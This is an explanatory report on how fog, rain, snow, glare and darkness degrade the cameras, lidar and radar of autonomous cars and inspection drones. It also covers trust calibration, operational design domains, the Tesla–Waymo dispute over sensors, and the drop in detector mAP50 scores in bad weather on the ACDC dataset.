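# How the reliability of autonomous cars and inspection drones changes with the weather, and how users are told

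## Background: reliability that depends on the weather

Autonomous cars and inspection drones depend on a perception system, which consists of sensors, usually including cameras, and software that finds and identifies objects, lanes or defects in the sensor data. Weather changes how well this system works. A drone that looks for potholes may be right nine times in ten on a clear morning, but only half the time on the same road with the same software if fog comes in that afternoon. It would then be unwise for the operator to keep relying on it as much as they did in the morning.

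In an experiment reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) analysed the choices of 116 people who flew a simulated drone along a road and checked marked spots for potholes. At each spot, participants could press "Auto" to take the drone's answer or "Manual" to examine the photograph themselves. The experimenters set the automatic inspection to be right 90% of the time in fine weather. After the sixth spot, a thunderstorm began. Visibility (the greatest distance at which an observer can tell a dark object from its background) dropped, the road images turned dark and foggy, and the experimenters cut the drone's success rate to 50%.

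Fifty percent accuracy is worse than a drone with no camera could achieve by answering "no pothole" every time. Of the 30 marked spots on the route, 20 had no pothole, so that drone would have been right two-thirds of the time. Okamura and Yamada also report the drop as a change in sensitivity (d′), which measures how far apart a detector's responses are when something is there and when nothing is. At a d′ of zero, the detector cannot distinguish the two. The drone's d′ was 1.8 in fine weather and 0.1 in the storm.

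### What an average leaves out

Reliability here means the share of occasions on which a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. Engineers have long treated the conditions as part of the definition. *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, by Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen, quotes the international electrotechnical vocabulary, which defines reliability as an ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". A reliability figure is therefore incomplete without its conditions. Conditional reliability is the figure for one kind of condition, such as dense fog.

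The pothole experiment illustrates how an overall accuracy figure can hide differences between weather conditions. Participants got 74% right across the first 15 spots, counting both the drone's answers and the humans' inspections. The five groups averaged between 86% and 94% in the fine period, and between 60% and 72% late in the storm. A manager who saw only the 74% would underestimate accuracy in fine weather and overestimate it late in the storm.

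A system's average reliability also depends on how often it operates in bad weather, even if the system itself doesn't change. If the automatic inspection alone is 90% reliable in fine weather and 50% in storms, its average is 86% when one flight in ten is in a storm and 70% when half are. A maker that tests in a dry region and sells in a wet one could therefore publish the 86% figure in good faith while its customers get 70%.

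Averages are still useful for planning. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019), a paper on autonomous ships, recommends assessing the probability and severity of each failure under every applicable condition, including low visibility, and then weighting each condition by how often it occurs. The resulting average is the right figure for an owner planning a year of operations, but it is little help to someone already in fog, who needs the figure for fog alone.

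### Three people who rely on these systems

Who that somebody is makes a large difference, and three settings cover most of the ground.

A car with partial automation steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. The driver can see fog, but it is much harder to see how the fog affects the car's cameras. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's partial automation system in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It later counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

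Another is a passenger in a driverless taxi, where no human in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines a passenger as someone who may summon the car and enter a destination but does not engage the technology, monitor the vehicle or drive it. The passenger's only decisions about relying on the car are whether to get in and perhaps whether to ask it to stop. The company that runs the fleet makes the other decisions about weather, and the passenger may never hear of them.

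The last is an operator who supervises an inspection drone or reads its results afterwards. Spahić and colleagues describe the offshore version, in which an unmanned system surveys an installation for corrosion, cracks or chemical leaks and reports warning signs to a control room. Errors are hard to see from there, because a drone that misses a crack in mist can send back a report that looks just like the report on a sound structure. An attentive driver, by contrast, feels the car drift when it loses its lane. Okamura and Yamada never told their participants the correct answers because, in practical inspection, the system has only its images and its own output, so it could rarely establish the correct answer at the time.

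### The operational design domain

Makers deal with weather first by setting limits. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) for which its makers designed it. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as possible parts of the domain. An entry on the *operational design domain* that follows the international standard vocabulary gives the typical example of a feature designed for low-speed traffic on controlled-access motorways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. The guide *Driving Automation Definitions* treats such a description, together with the level of automation, as the developer's promise to the public.

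Regulators increasingly hold manufacturers to this promise. The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft that the law firm Sidley summarised in March required manufacturers to describe the domain, including weather and lighting (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). California goes further and requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are incapable, by design, of driving autonomously outside the domain (California DMV, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*).

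An operational design domain has a fixed boundary, but reliability usually declines gradually as the weather worsens. If a maker sets the limit at a visibility of 200 metres, the car does not suddenly become unreliable at 199 metres, and it may already be considerably less reliable at 300 metres, well within the limit. A car operating within its domain is therefore not necessarily as reliable as it would be on a clear day.

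The other gap is that a domain is only a description. A person or software has to check it against the actual weather, and "fair weather" is too vague to compare with a measurement.

### Who has to notice the weather

The level of driving automation determines who makes the comparison. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that California's rules refer to, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* contains the part relevant here.

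At Level 2, or partial automation, the driver decides whether and when to switch the system on or off, so the driver has to notice the fog. The system may also watch for bad visibility, but the table does not list that among the system's duties.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its domain and must detect when it is about to leave that domain. It must then issue a takeover request, a signal for a human to resume control, early enough for the human to respond. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must stay receptive to the request.

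At Level 4, the level of today's driverless taxis, nobody in the vehicle needs to respond. If the car cannot continue, it must bring itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, which California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. People outside the vehicle still have duties. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technically equivalent international edition, gives the example of a closed-campus fleet in which a dispatching entity verifies that each vehicle is ready, engages its system, and disengages it when the vehicle leaves service. Even Level 5 is limited to road conditions that a human driver could manage.

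The system's design determines these roles, regardless of what the people in the car are doing. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. A system's level therefore indicates who should notice fog, but it isn't evidence that anyone will.

This scheme covers only road vehicles, not inspection drones. Gorman and Payne describe an older engineering practice of delivering a system with warnings about its limits and leaving the user to check the conditions before and during use. They point out that an autonomous system may have no user present to do this. An operator in a distant control room falls between these two cases, because they are responsible for the result but cannot see the conditions directly.

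### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do its task in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a decision to the system unchecked. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adopts a widely used definition of trust from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, and treats trust as only one influence on reliance. It notes that an operator with a very high workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it. In the pothole experiment, a participant might well have likewise pressed "Auto" out of haste, since the whole flight had a time limit and the designers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15.

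Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual reliability. People over-trust a system when they trust it more than its reliability warrants, and under-trust it when they trust it less. Hobbs and colleagues connect over-trust with misuse, where people use automation in situations that do not suit it, and under-trust with disuse, where they turn down automation that would have helped.

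Okamura and Yamada put these definitions into symbols, roughly as follows. Let R be the system's reliability and T the person's estimate of it. Trust is calibrated when T = R, over-trust is T > R, and under-trust is T < R. Because nobody can observe T directly, they also use the person's own success rate at the task, M, and the person's estimate of that rate, S, which is in effect self-confidence. If someone presses "Auto", then presumably T > S. If M > R as well, the person would have done the task more reliably than the system, and Okamura and Yamada count this as over-trust. They count it as under-trust when T < S and the person does the work by hand, although M < R.

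People often over-trusted the drone in this way during the storm. Late in the storm, those who inspected by hand were right at least 86% of the time, while the drone was right 50% of the time. Yet the comparison group, which got no prompts to reconsider, chose to inspect only 22% of the spots by hand in that period. This was up from 15% in fine weather, but the difference was not statistically significant.

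The observable definition of over-trust is narrower than the plain one. Someone who believes the drone is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, over-trusts it in the plain sense. But if that person's own success rate is 80%, pressing "Auto" is still the better choice, so the observable test detects nothing wrong. The mistaken belief does no harm until worse weather makes the drone less reliable.

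Some writers also do not clearly separate belief from behaviour. *When to Trust the Machine*, on collaboration between people and AI, describes calibrated trust as a state in which *reliance* matches reliability. The distinction matters to designers because a driver who leaves the system on in fog because of a wrong belief about it needs information, but more of the same information will not help a driver who knows better and is merely tired.

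### Two kinds of calibration

In this field, "calibration" can refer to a person's trust or to a model's confidence scores, and the two are easily confused. Many perception models give each output a confidence score, which estimates how likely that output is to be correct. Confidence calibration is how well those scores match the share of outputs that are correct. If a model gives a thousand detections a score of 0.9 and about 900 of them are real, its scores at that level are well calibrated. Engineers can check this property of a model without involving users.

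A model's confidence calibration and a driver's trust calibration can fail independently. If a model still assigns scores of 0.9 in fog when only 60% of those detections are real, its confidence is poorly calibrated, but a driver who has learned to discount the system in fog may still have well-calibrated trust. Or the scores may drop as they should while the driver, who never sees them, trusts the car as much as before.

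The two are connected when a design uses the scores to decide when a human should step in. In *Confidence-Based Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, Ibrahim (2025) examines a rule under which the team adopts the AI's recommendation if its confidence is above a chosen threshold, and the human decides if it is below. With the imaginary model above and a threshold of 0.8, the team would accept all the foggy detections, including the 40% that were wrong, without referring any to the human.

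### The order of the work

People can match their reliance on a system to the weather only if its reliability has been measured in conditions such as fog. Measurements made in advance don't show how the weather is affecting the sensors now, so the system also needs a runtime monitor, which is software that estimates during operation whether the system's perception is still reliable. The monitor's result then has to reach a person. How people's trust changes after successes, failures and changes in the weather limits what any display can achieve, so designers need to understand this before choosing how to show the system's current state and how early and forcefully to warn when a human must act. The system has to stop when conditions leave no safe way to continue, or when a human would need to act but there is no driver to warn, as in a driverless taxi.

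## How fog, rain, snow and glare degrade cameras, lidar and radar

Weather can make a perception system miss an object, detect it too late, or report something that is not there. A car will not brake for a pedestrian it misses, and it may brake hard in front of a lorry for one who doesn't exist. Designers therefore have to know which error to expect, and that depends on the sensor as well as the weather. Cameras record the light that reaches them from the scene. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional picture. Radar does much the same with radio waves, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching.

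### Fog, dust and lost contrast

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that deflect light. Some of the light from a distant object therefore never reaches the camera, while daylight from elsewhere scatters into the line of sight and lays a grey veil over the picture. Airborne dust does the same. Objects lose contrast, which is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, as a fraction of the background's brightness. In uniform fog the loss is exponential:

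C(d) = C₀·e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres, and β is the extinction coefficient, which measures how much light the fog scatters or absorbs per metre. Each extra metre removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast.

The same law links β to visibility. Suppose the lowest contrast at which an observer can pick out an object is 5%. A black object has C₀ = 1, so the visibility V is the distance at which e^(−βV) = 0.05, which gives V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β. At a visibility of 200 m, β is about 0.015 per metre, and at 50 m it is about 0.06 per metre.

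A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) covers 37.5 m if it takes 1.5 seconds to detect a hazard and start braking. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 25²/(2 × 6) ≈ 52 m, so the car needs about 90 m to stop. At that distance, a black object keeps about 26% of its contrast when visibility is 200 m but only about 0.5% when visibility is 50 m, so a fourfold drop in visibility reduces contrast more than fiftyfold.

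On the road, fog mainly causes late detections, because the object eventually comes into view. If the car's software also needs 5% contrast, it will detect the black object at 50 m, 40 m too late. The car would have to slow to about 17 m/s (62 km/h) to stop in time. Most hazards are harder to pick out than a black object against a pale sky. A grey coat against grey asphalt might start with a contrast of 20%, which would fall to about 5% at 90 m even with 200 m of visibility.

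An inspection drone works at much shorter range than a car. From 10 m, a crack would keep about 55% of its contrast in fog with 50 m visibility. But a drone that passes a faint crack only once will miss it if too little contrast remains, whereas a car gets a closer look a second later.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a car would detect a stop sign in time to stop. In a driving simulator, the car approached the sign at 30 mph while five object detectors processed its camera images. The detectors passed if their average confidence score for the sign reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of it, the distance the car needed to stop on a dry road. In the first round, which covered 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, fog and low light degraded detection more than any other weather condition.

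The most striking failures may not be due to weather alone, though. In one run with cloud, rain, fog and darkness together, the average score reached 0.75 only 11 to 12 m from the sign, but a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. In clear daylight with the ambulance there, the detectors did not reach 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 m, so the bad weather shortened the distance by only about two metres. The effect of fog alone is clearer for one detector, whose average score fell steadily as the fog thickened, even with nothing in front of the sign.

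### Water and dirt on the lens

A raindrop on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it bends and blurs a patch of the image. Unlike fog, which leaves nearby objects visible, a drop can hide a near object as completely as a distant one. The usual result is a missed detection, often brief, because the object reappears when it moves out of the blurred patch or the drop runs off. Mud, ice and condensation last longer and can block a camera's view until something removes them.

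Vassilev and colleagues' simulated rain included droplets on the camera, and in one night run detection flickered. The average score for the stop sign, again partly behind the ambulance, rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and then climbed past 0.75. A car that acted on each score as it arrived could start to brake and then release the brakes.

Waymo (2026), which runs the largest US driverless taxi service, says the sensors on its sixth-generation vehicles have built-in cleaning systems. Cleaning does not always work. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes a talk in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, showed a car that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

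### Snow in the air and on the road

Falling snow scatters light as fog does, and large flakes near the camera also cross the image as bright blobs that can briefly hide a small or distant object. Tracking an object over several frames helps, but it delays detection.

Snow on the ground covers the lane markings. Even a better camera cannot detect paint under five centimetres of snow, and neither can lidar or radar. The system misses the lane or follows a false one, since a wheel track or the edge of a ploughed strip can look like a painted line. A detailed map can supply the lane positions instead. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using maps as an additional input that is especially helpful in poor visibility. But a map shows the lanes as painted, and drivers in deep snow often follow the ruts instead.

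### Glare and darkness

When the sun is low and straight ahead, parts of a camera's image sensor can receive more light than they can record. Those areas of the image turn white, hiding whatever was there. Glare can come on within a second as a car leaves a tunnel or turns a corner, so an object the system was tracking may vanish and reappear much closer. Glare also causes false detections, because light reflecting inside the lens leaves bright spots that software can mistake for lamps, and sun shining into a traffic signal can make an unlit lamp look lit. Cameras with a wide dynamic range, which can record very bright and very dark areas in a single image, reduce the problem.

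Darkness is easy to overlook when a system's limits are set by visibility, because visibility describes how clear the air is. On a clear night, visibility can be 20 km, but a camera may still fail to detect a dark animal 30 m away.

Tesla's driverless taxis, which rely on cameras, have run into this limit. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, blamed the restricted night service on pets that are hard to see. *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, explains that a small grey animal on grey ground in low light has little contrast with its background. The service in Austin, Texas, originally ran until midnight, but Tesla cut that to 10 p.m. and later extended it to 11 p.m. In the contrast law, C₀ for such an animal is already close to zero, so the animal is hard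 to find even in clear air. The likely error is a missed detection or one that comes too late.

### Wet roads and standing water

A dry road scatters light in all directions, but a wet one reflects it more like a mirror. At night, a camera picks up upside-down reflections of headlights, brake lights and signs in the road surface, which can cause false detections. Reflections can also obscure the lane markings, causing the system to miss them.

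Rain also lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a driver who reacts in one second at 30 mph needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. If a wet surface halves the deceleration in the motorway example to 3 m/s², the car needs about 142 m instead of 90 m. At a visibility of 200 m, a black object 142 m away keeps 12% of its contrast. If the car first detects the object between 90 and 142 m away, it can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one.

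Standing water is perhaps the most awkward case, because the camera may record it clearly and the system still misses it, possibly with a high confidence score. A still sheet of water reflects a grey sky and looks like smooth, empty road, and the image doesn't show how deep it is. Lidar doesn't reliably help, because a pulse that strikes calm water at a shallow angle mostly reflects away from the car and produces no echo. The resulting gap in the lidar data could mean water, but very dark asphalt can leave a similar gap.

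### How lidar and radar fail

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but it loses range in dense fog. Light reaching a camera crosses the fog once, from the object to the lens, while a lidar pulse has to go out and come back. Fog therefore multiplies the strength of the echo by e^(−2βd), where d is the distance to the object and β is the fog's extinction coefficient. If the fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, an echo from 90 m away has 7% of its clear-air strength when visibility is 200 m, and about 0.002% when it is 50 m. These percentages are not directly comparable with the camera's, because lidar detection depends on the echo being stronger than the sensor's electronic noise, not on the object's contrast with its background.

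Lidar also produces a kind of false detection that cameras rarely do, because droplets and flakes close to the sensor reflect its light back. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a work on laser sources, notes that a lidar in rain or snow can pass the positions of raindrops or snowflakes to the vehicle's navigation system. Software can filter out isolated points, but a filter that is too aggressive will also remove the few real points from a distant pedestrian.

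Fog degrades radar far less than cameras or lidar because radar uses much longer waves. Yan and Bengtsson explain in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) that particles scatter waves only weakly if the particles are small compared with the wavelength. Car radar typically works at 77 to 79 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm, and fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller. Raindrops can be a few millimetres across, so heavy rain weakens radar signals more than fog does.

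Radar's long wavelength also makes its picture coarse. Yan and Bengtsson describe field tests on a railway in which radar detected more obstacles than cameras, particularly far away, but sometimes merged two neighbouring objects into one. This hardly matters at a level crossing, where a train should stop for either object, but it matters more for a car passing a child standing beside a parked van.

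Radar has weather problems too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists dirt on the radar's cover, which weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings, which create "ghost targets". A ghost appears when a radio wave bounces off a wall or barrier on its way to or from a real object, so the radar places a second object where there is none.

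### What combining sensors gains, and how it fails

Cameras, lidar and radar are combined because they have different weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose that in a certain fog a camera misses 20% of pedestrians and a radar misses 10%. If the two fail independently, a car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian will miss 2%. A car that brakes only when both report one will miss 28%, more than either sensor misses alone.

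But the "either" rule gives more false alarms than the "both" rule. If each sensor wrongly reports a pedestrian on 1% of empty stretches of road, the "either" rule gives false alarms on about 2% of them and the "both" rule on 0.01%. So neither rule is right in all conditions. A good system has to detect which sensor the weather has degraded and weight each sensor accordingly.

Multiplying two sensors' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently. Fog degrades cameras and lidar together, so they tend to miss the same pedestrians. In the worst case, if one misses 20% of pedestrians and the other 10%, the pair still misses 10%, not the 2% that multiplying gives. In fog, adding radar should help more than adding a second optical sensor, because fog barely affects radar.

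In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models that interpret both images and language handle disagreement between sensors. Using real recordings from fog, rain, snow and darkness, they asked the models which sensor gave the most reliable view of an object and whether the sensors' observations were consistent. The models were poor at judging how well each sensor could observe an object, and often chose a cautious action without knowing where the danger was. They received lidar and radar data as overhead images, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the purpose-built software in a driverless taxi, but it suggests that weighing sensors against each other in bad weather is hard in itself.

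Possenti and colleagues point out that combining sensors may also mask a degraded one without identifying which it is or what is wrong with it. If mud covers the camera and the lidar compensates, the car drives normally and nobody learns that it has lost its safety margin. When the car next enters fog, the lidar is affected too.

### Are cameras enough?

Companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs more than cameras. Tesla says cameras are enough, and stopped putting radar in its cars in 2021. Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar.

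Tesla's side can point out that people drive by sight. Dolgov accepts this and, according to Electrek, told his audience that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he argues that a car with nobody at the wheel has to do much better than that, and that the safety of a system with weak sensors stops improving too early. Careful drivers also slow down in fog because they cannot see well enough.

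Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, went further in January 2026, saying that cameras already capture enough information and that the remaining problem is AI, New India Abroad reported. His claim has some merit, because a camera can record differences in brightness that a person would never notice, and better software can use them.

However, the contrast law implies that this helps little in dense fog. With 50 m of visibility, software that needs a tenth of the usual contrast (0.5% instead of 5%) would detect a black object at about 88 m instead of 50 m. That is still just short of the 90 m the car needs, and a difference of 0.5% is about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, raises the general objection in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that AI can do little with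 what the sensors cannot see.

Tesla and Waymo both offer evidence, but an outsider could check little of it. *馬斯克嘲激光雷達是傻子 Tesla堅持純視覺 中國車企推千線規格* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes a video by a Tesla owner who said that the latest driving software had completely eliminated fog, to which Musk replied "Yup". A video like that does not establish how far away the car could detect a pedestrian. Waymo told Axios that when it trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. This is the right comparison, but the article gives no figures, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result. Dolgov's footage of a Phoenix dust storm, in which lidar picks out a pedestrian whom the camera barely records, shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

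Musk also argues that extra sensors do harm. In an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and said that turning off the radar had made Teslas safer. Disagreement between sensors is a real problem, as the "either" and "both" rules show. A poor radar that detects objects that aren't there can make a car brake unnecessarily, and removing it may well have improved the system Tesla had at the time.

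A camera-only car avoids disagreement between sensors, but when fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the car has no other type of sensor that might detect them. Dolgov also rejects the idea that the software must choose one sensor over the others. Waymo's software processes each sensor's data separately and then merges the results into a single view, so a weak signal from one sensor can add to a weak signal from another.

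Musk also wrote in the post that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor conflict. By February 2026, however, Waymo was describing an expanding network of freeway routes. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* (2026) reports that in November California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars entered active construction zones, and that the company paused freeway service across the US. Nothing in that account suggests that sensor conflict was the cause.

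Cost is the plainest argument for cameras. Tesla offered its two-seat Cybercab to a few invited customers at $29,990, while Electrek had heard in August that a complete Waymo vehicle was approaching $60,000. The gap is narrowing as lidar gets cheaper. HK01 reports that simpler car lidars in China now cost on the order of 1,000 yuan (about $150) and that lidar is starting to appear on cars priced around 100,000 yuan. A taxi operator can also spread the cost of a sensor over years of paid trips, which a private buyer cannot.

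The companies' safety figures do not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the fleets differ in their software, maps, routes and supervision, and the published totals are not broken down by weather. Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles, while Tesla's taxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Musk said in December 2026 that Tesla's supervised system was seven times safer than manual driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

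For physical reasons, cars in bad weather benefit from having other sensors besides cameras, especially radar in fog. A camera-only car is not necessarily dangerous, because its maker can keep it off the road or make it drive slowly whenever the cameras cannot detect hazards in time. Tesla has partly done this by shortening its evening hours. Such a service stops more often, and its safety depends on recognising those conditions before the car is in trouble.

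## Measuring how much driving perception loses in bad weather

A maker that plans to keep its cars off the road in some weather has to know how much each kind of weather reduces their performance. The contrast law explains why fog makes objects harder to detect, but it cannot predict how many pedestrians a particular detector will miss. Finding that out requires testing the detector, and the result depends heavily on how the test is set up.

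### Setting up the test

The tester should start by listing every condition the operational design domain allows, as well as weather just beyond it, because a car can drive into fog that nobody forecast.

Ordinary driving footage contains too little bad weather to measure its effect on perception. Rothmeier (2024), in *Time To Shine*, tabulated the weather in several large driving datasets. BDD100K, a widely used American collection, is 82.8% clear, 8.9% snow, 8.0% rain and 0.2% fog, so 10,000 images drawn from it at random would include about 20 with fog. Two older collections, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain no bad weather.

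Researchers deliberately drive in bad weather to collect images. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) spent several days driving around Switzerland with a camera and selected 4,006 images, split almost equally between fog, rain, snow and night. Each recording had only one of the four conditions, so darkness could not be mistaken for an effect of fog. They also drove the same routes in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each image with a clear one of the same place.

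The next step is to grade how severe the weather is. The label "fog" is too vague, because contrast falls steeply as visibility drops. Testers can record visibility in metres, rainfall in millimetres per hour and light in lux, but many datasets have only one grade. ACDC's fog images, for example, show intense fog but come with no visibility measurements. Testers have more control in a fog chamber. Princeton University's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* lists one chamber recording made at several fog densities, in which a laser scanner measured the true shape of the scene.

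Bad weather also makes it harder for people to label what is in each image. ACDC's annotators first labelled whatever they were sure of, then used the video and the paired clear image to fill in more. This took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or more than 13,000 hours in total. The clear image can help them label a hidden kerb, but not a car that was there only on the foggy day. If the video doesn't show the car either, it stays unlabelled, and detectors aren't penalised for missing it. Tests on real fog therefore probably understate how much fog harms detection.

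### What mAP50 measures

Most studies of object detectors use a score called mean average precision. Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and a detector draws four boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right, so the detector misses one pedestrian. The share of boxes so far that are right is 1/1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The missed pedestrian counts as zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.69.

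The mAP is the mean of this figure over all types of object. The "50" in mAP50 means that a detector's box counts as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least 50% of the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the detector's is 30 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 7,000/13,000, or 54%, so the box counts as correct. At 40 pixels, the overlap drops to 43%, which is below the threshold.

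mAP50 is convenient for comparing detectors because it penalises both missed objects and false detections. But it isn't a reliability figure, since an mAP50 of 0.68 does not mean that a car detects 68% of pedestrians. It also depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If fog halved every confidence score in the example, the average precision would still be 0.69, but a car that brakes only for scores above 0.75 might no longer brake for anyone.

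To express the effect of weather, researchers usually give the relative drop from clear weather:

Drop = (mAP in clear weather − mAP in bad weather) / mAP in clear weather × 100%

### Clear-day training, bad-weather testing

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on ACDC without further training. Three are YOLO models, which find all objects in a single pass over the image. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions and then classifies them. The fifth, DETR, uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

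The best detector, YOLO11m, had an mAP50 of 0.682 on clear BDD100K images, 0.688 in fog, 0.517 in rain and 0.516 in snow. At night it scored 0.317, a drop of 54% from clear. The table gives the range of drops across the five detectors, with the number of labelled test objects in brackets. Mahin and colleagues record a drop of zero where a detector scored higher in bad weather than in clear.

| Type of object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
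|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% |
| Cars | 0–11% (2,134) | 6–15% (7,197) | under 1% (2,371) | 22–34% (2,000) |
| Buses | 0% (23) | 51–68% (200) | 45–66% (68) | 77–88% (57) |
| Trucks | 0–12% (401) | 2–39% (553) | 24–40% (173) | 73–91% (22) |
| People | 9–13% (238) | 21–27% (1,826) | 1–11% (778) | 35–49% (829) |

The results for people matter most for safety. YOLO11m detected 55% of the labelled people in clear weather and 36% at night, while the share of its "person" boxes that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. The 55% is less alarming than it looks because the labels include many small, distant people.

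The drop in bus detection in rain is surprising, because a large vehicle ought to be easier to see than a small one. Mahin and colleagues attribute the drop to a dependence on light and contrast. Scarce training data seems at least as likely a cause. The training images contained 51 cars for every bus, and a detector trained on relatively few buses has trouble recognizing one when rain blurs the picture.

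The relative drop can also mislead a buyer. Averaged over the four conditions, Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score, the most of the five detectors, while the YOLO detectors kept 73% to 75%. But YOLO11m scored higher than Faster R-CNN in every condition, including rain (0.52 against 0.45) and night (0.32 against 0.28), so a buyer who chose the detector with the smallest relative drop would get a lower-scoring one. DETR kept the least, 69%, but its clear-weather score was only 0.28. It had probably not learned the task properly, so its result is weak evidence about transformers in general.

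### How much of the drop is weather?

Some of these figures rest on very few objects. At night, each of the three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks, or 23%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n objects:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 5 trucks found out of 22, the interval runs from 10% to 43%. YOLO11m found 59% of trucks in clear weather, so it almost certainly did worse at night, but the share it found could have fallen by anywhere from about 26% to 83% in relative terms. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the trucks as independent, and ACDC's images can be as little as 50 metres apart, so one truck may appear in several.

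The small groups also strongly affect the headline figures, because each type of object counts equally in the mean. Half of the night score comes from 79 buses and trucks, and the other half from 2,829 cars and people. When only cars and people are counted, YOLO11m's score drops by 27% at night instead of 54%. It drops by 14% in rain and by about the same amount in fog (5%) as in snow (4%). Night is the worst condition either way, but a designer shouldn't use the 54% figure in a safety calculation.

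The two datasets were also filmed with different cameras and on different roads, American in BDD100K and Swiss in ACDC. YOLOv8m found 17 of the 23 buses in fog, or 74%, but only 55% of buses in clear weather. Fog can't make buses easier to find, so either this was luck or the Swiss buses were closer or otherwise easier to see. The same kind of difference could hide a real loss in fog or exaggerate one in rain. The set-up varied even within ACDC, where Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow.

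ACDC's paired clear images would have been a better baseline than BDD100K, because they show the same roads through the same model of camera. A drop measured against them would be affected much less by differences between Swiss roads and the American roads in BDD100K.

The rain figures also need caution because Mahin and colleagues don't explain where all their rain images came from. They list 1,661, but Sakaridis and colleagues describe ACDC as having 1,000, half of them with public labels.

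Finally, the detectors were trained only on clear-day images. This deliberately tests how well such training carries over to bad weather, but no carmaker would train a car this way. Mahin and colleagues left out night scenes, which make up about 40% of BDD100K's object detection images. The performance drops they measured therefore combine the loss of information that the weather destroyed with the loss of information that was still in the image but that the detectors had not learned to use. Training can reduce only the second kind of loss.

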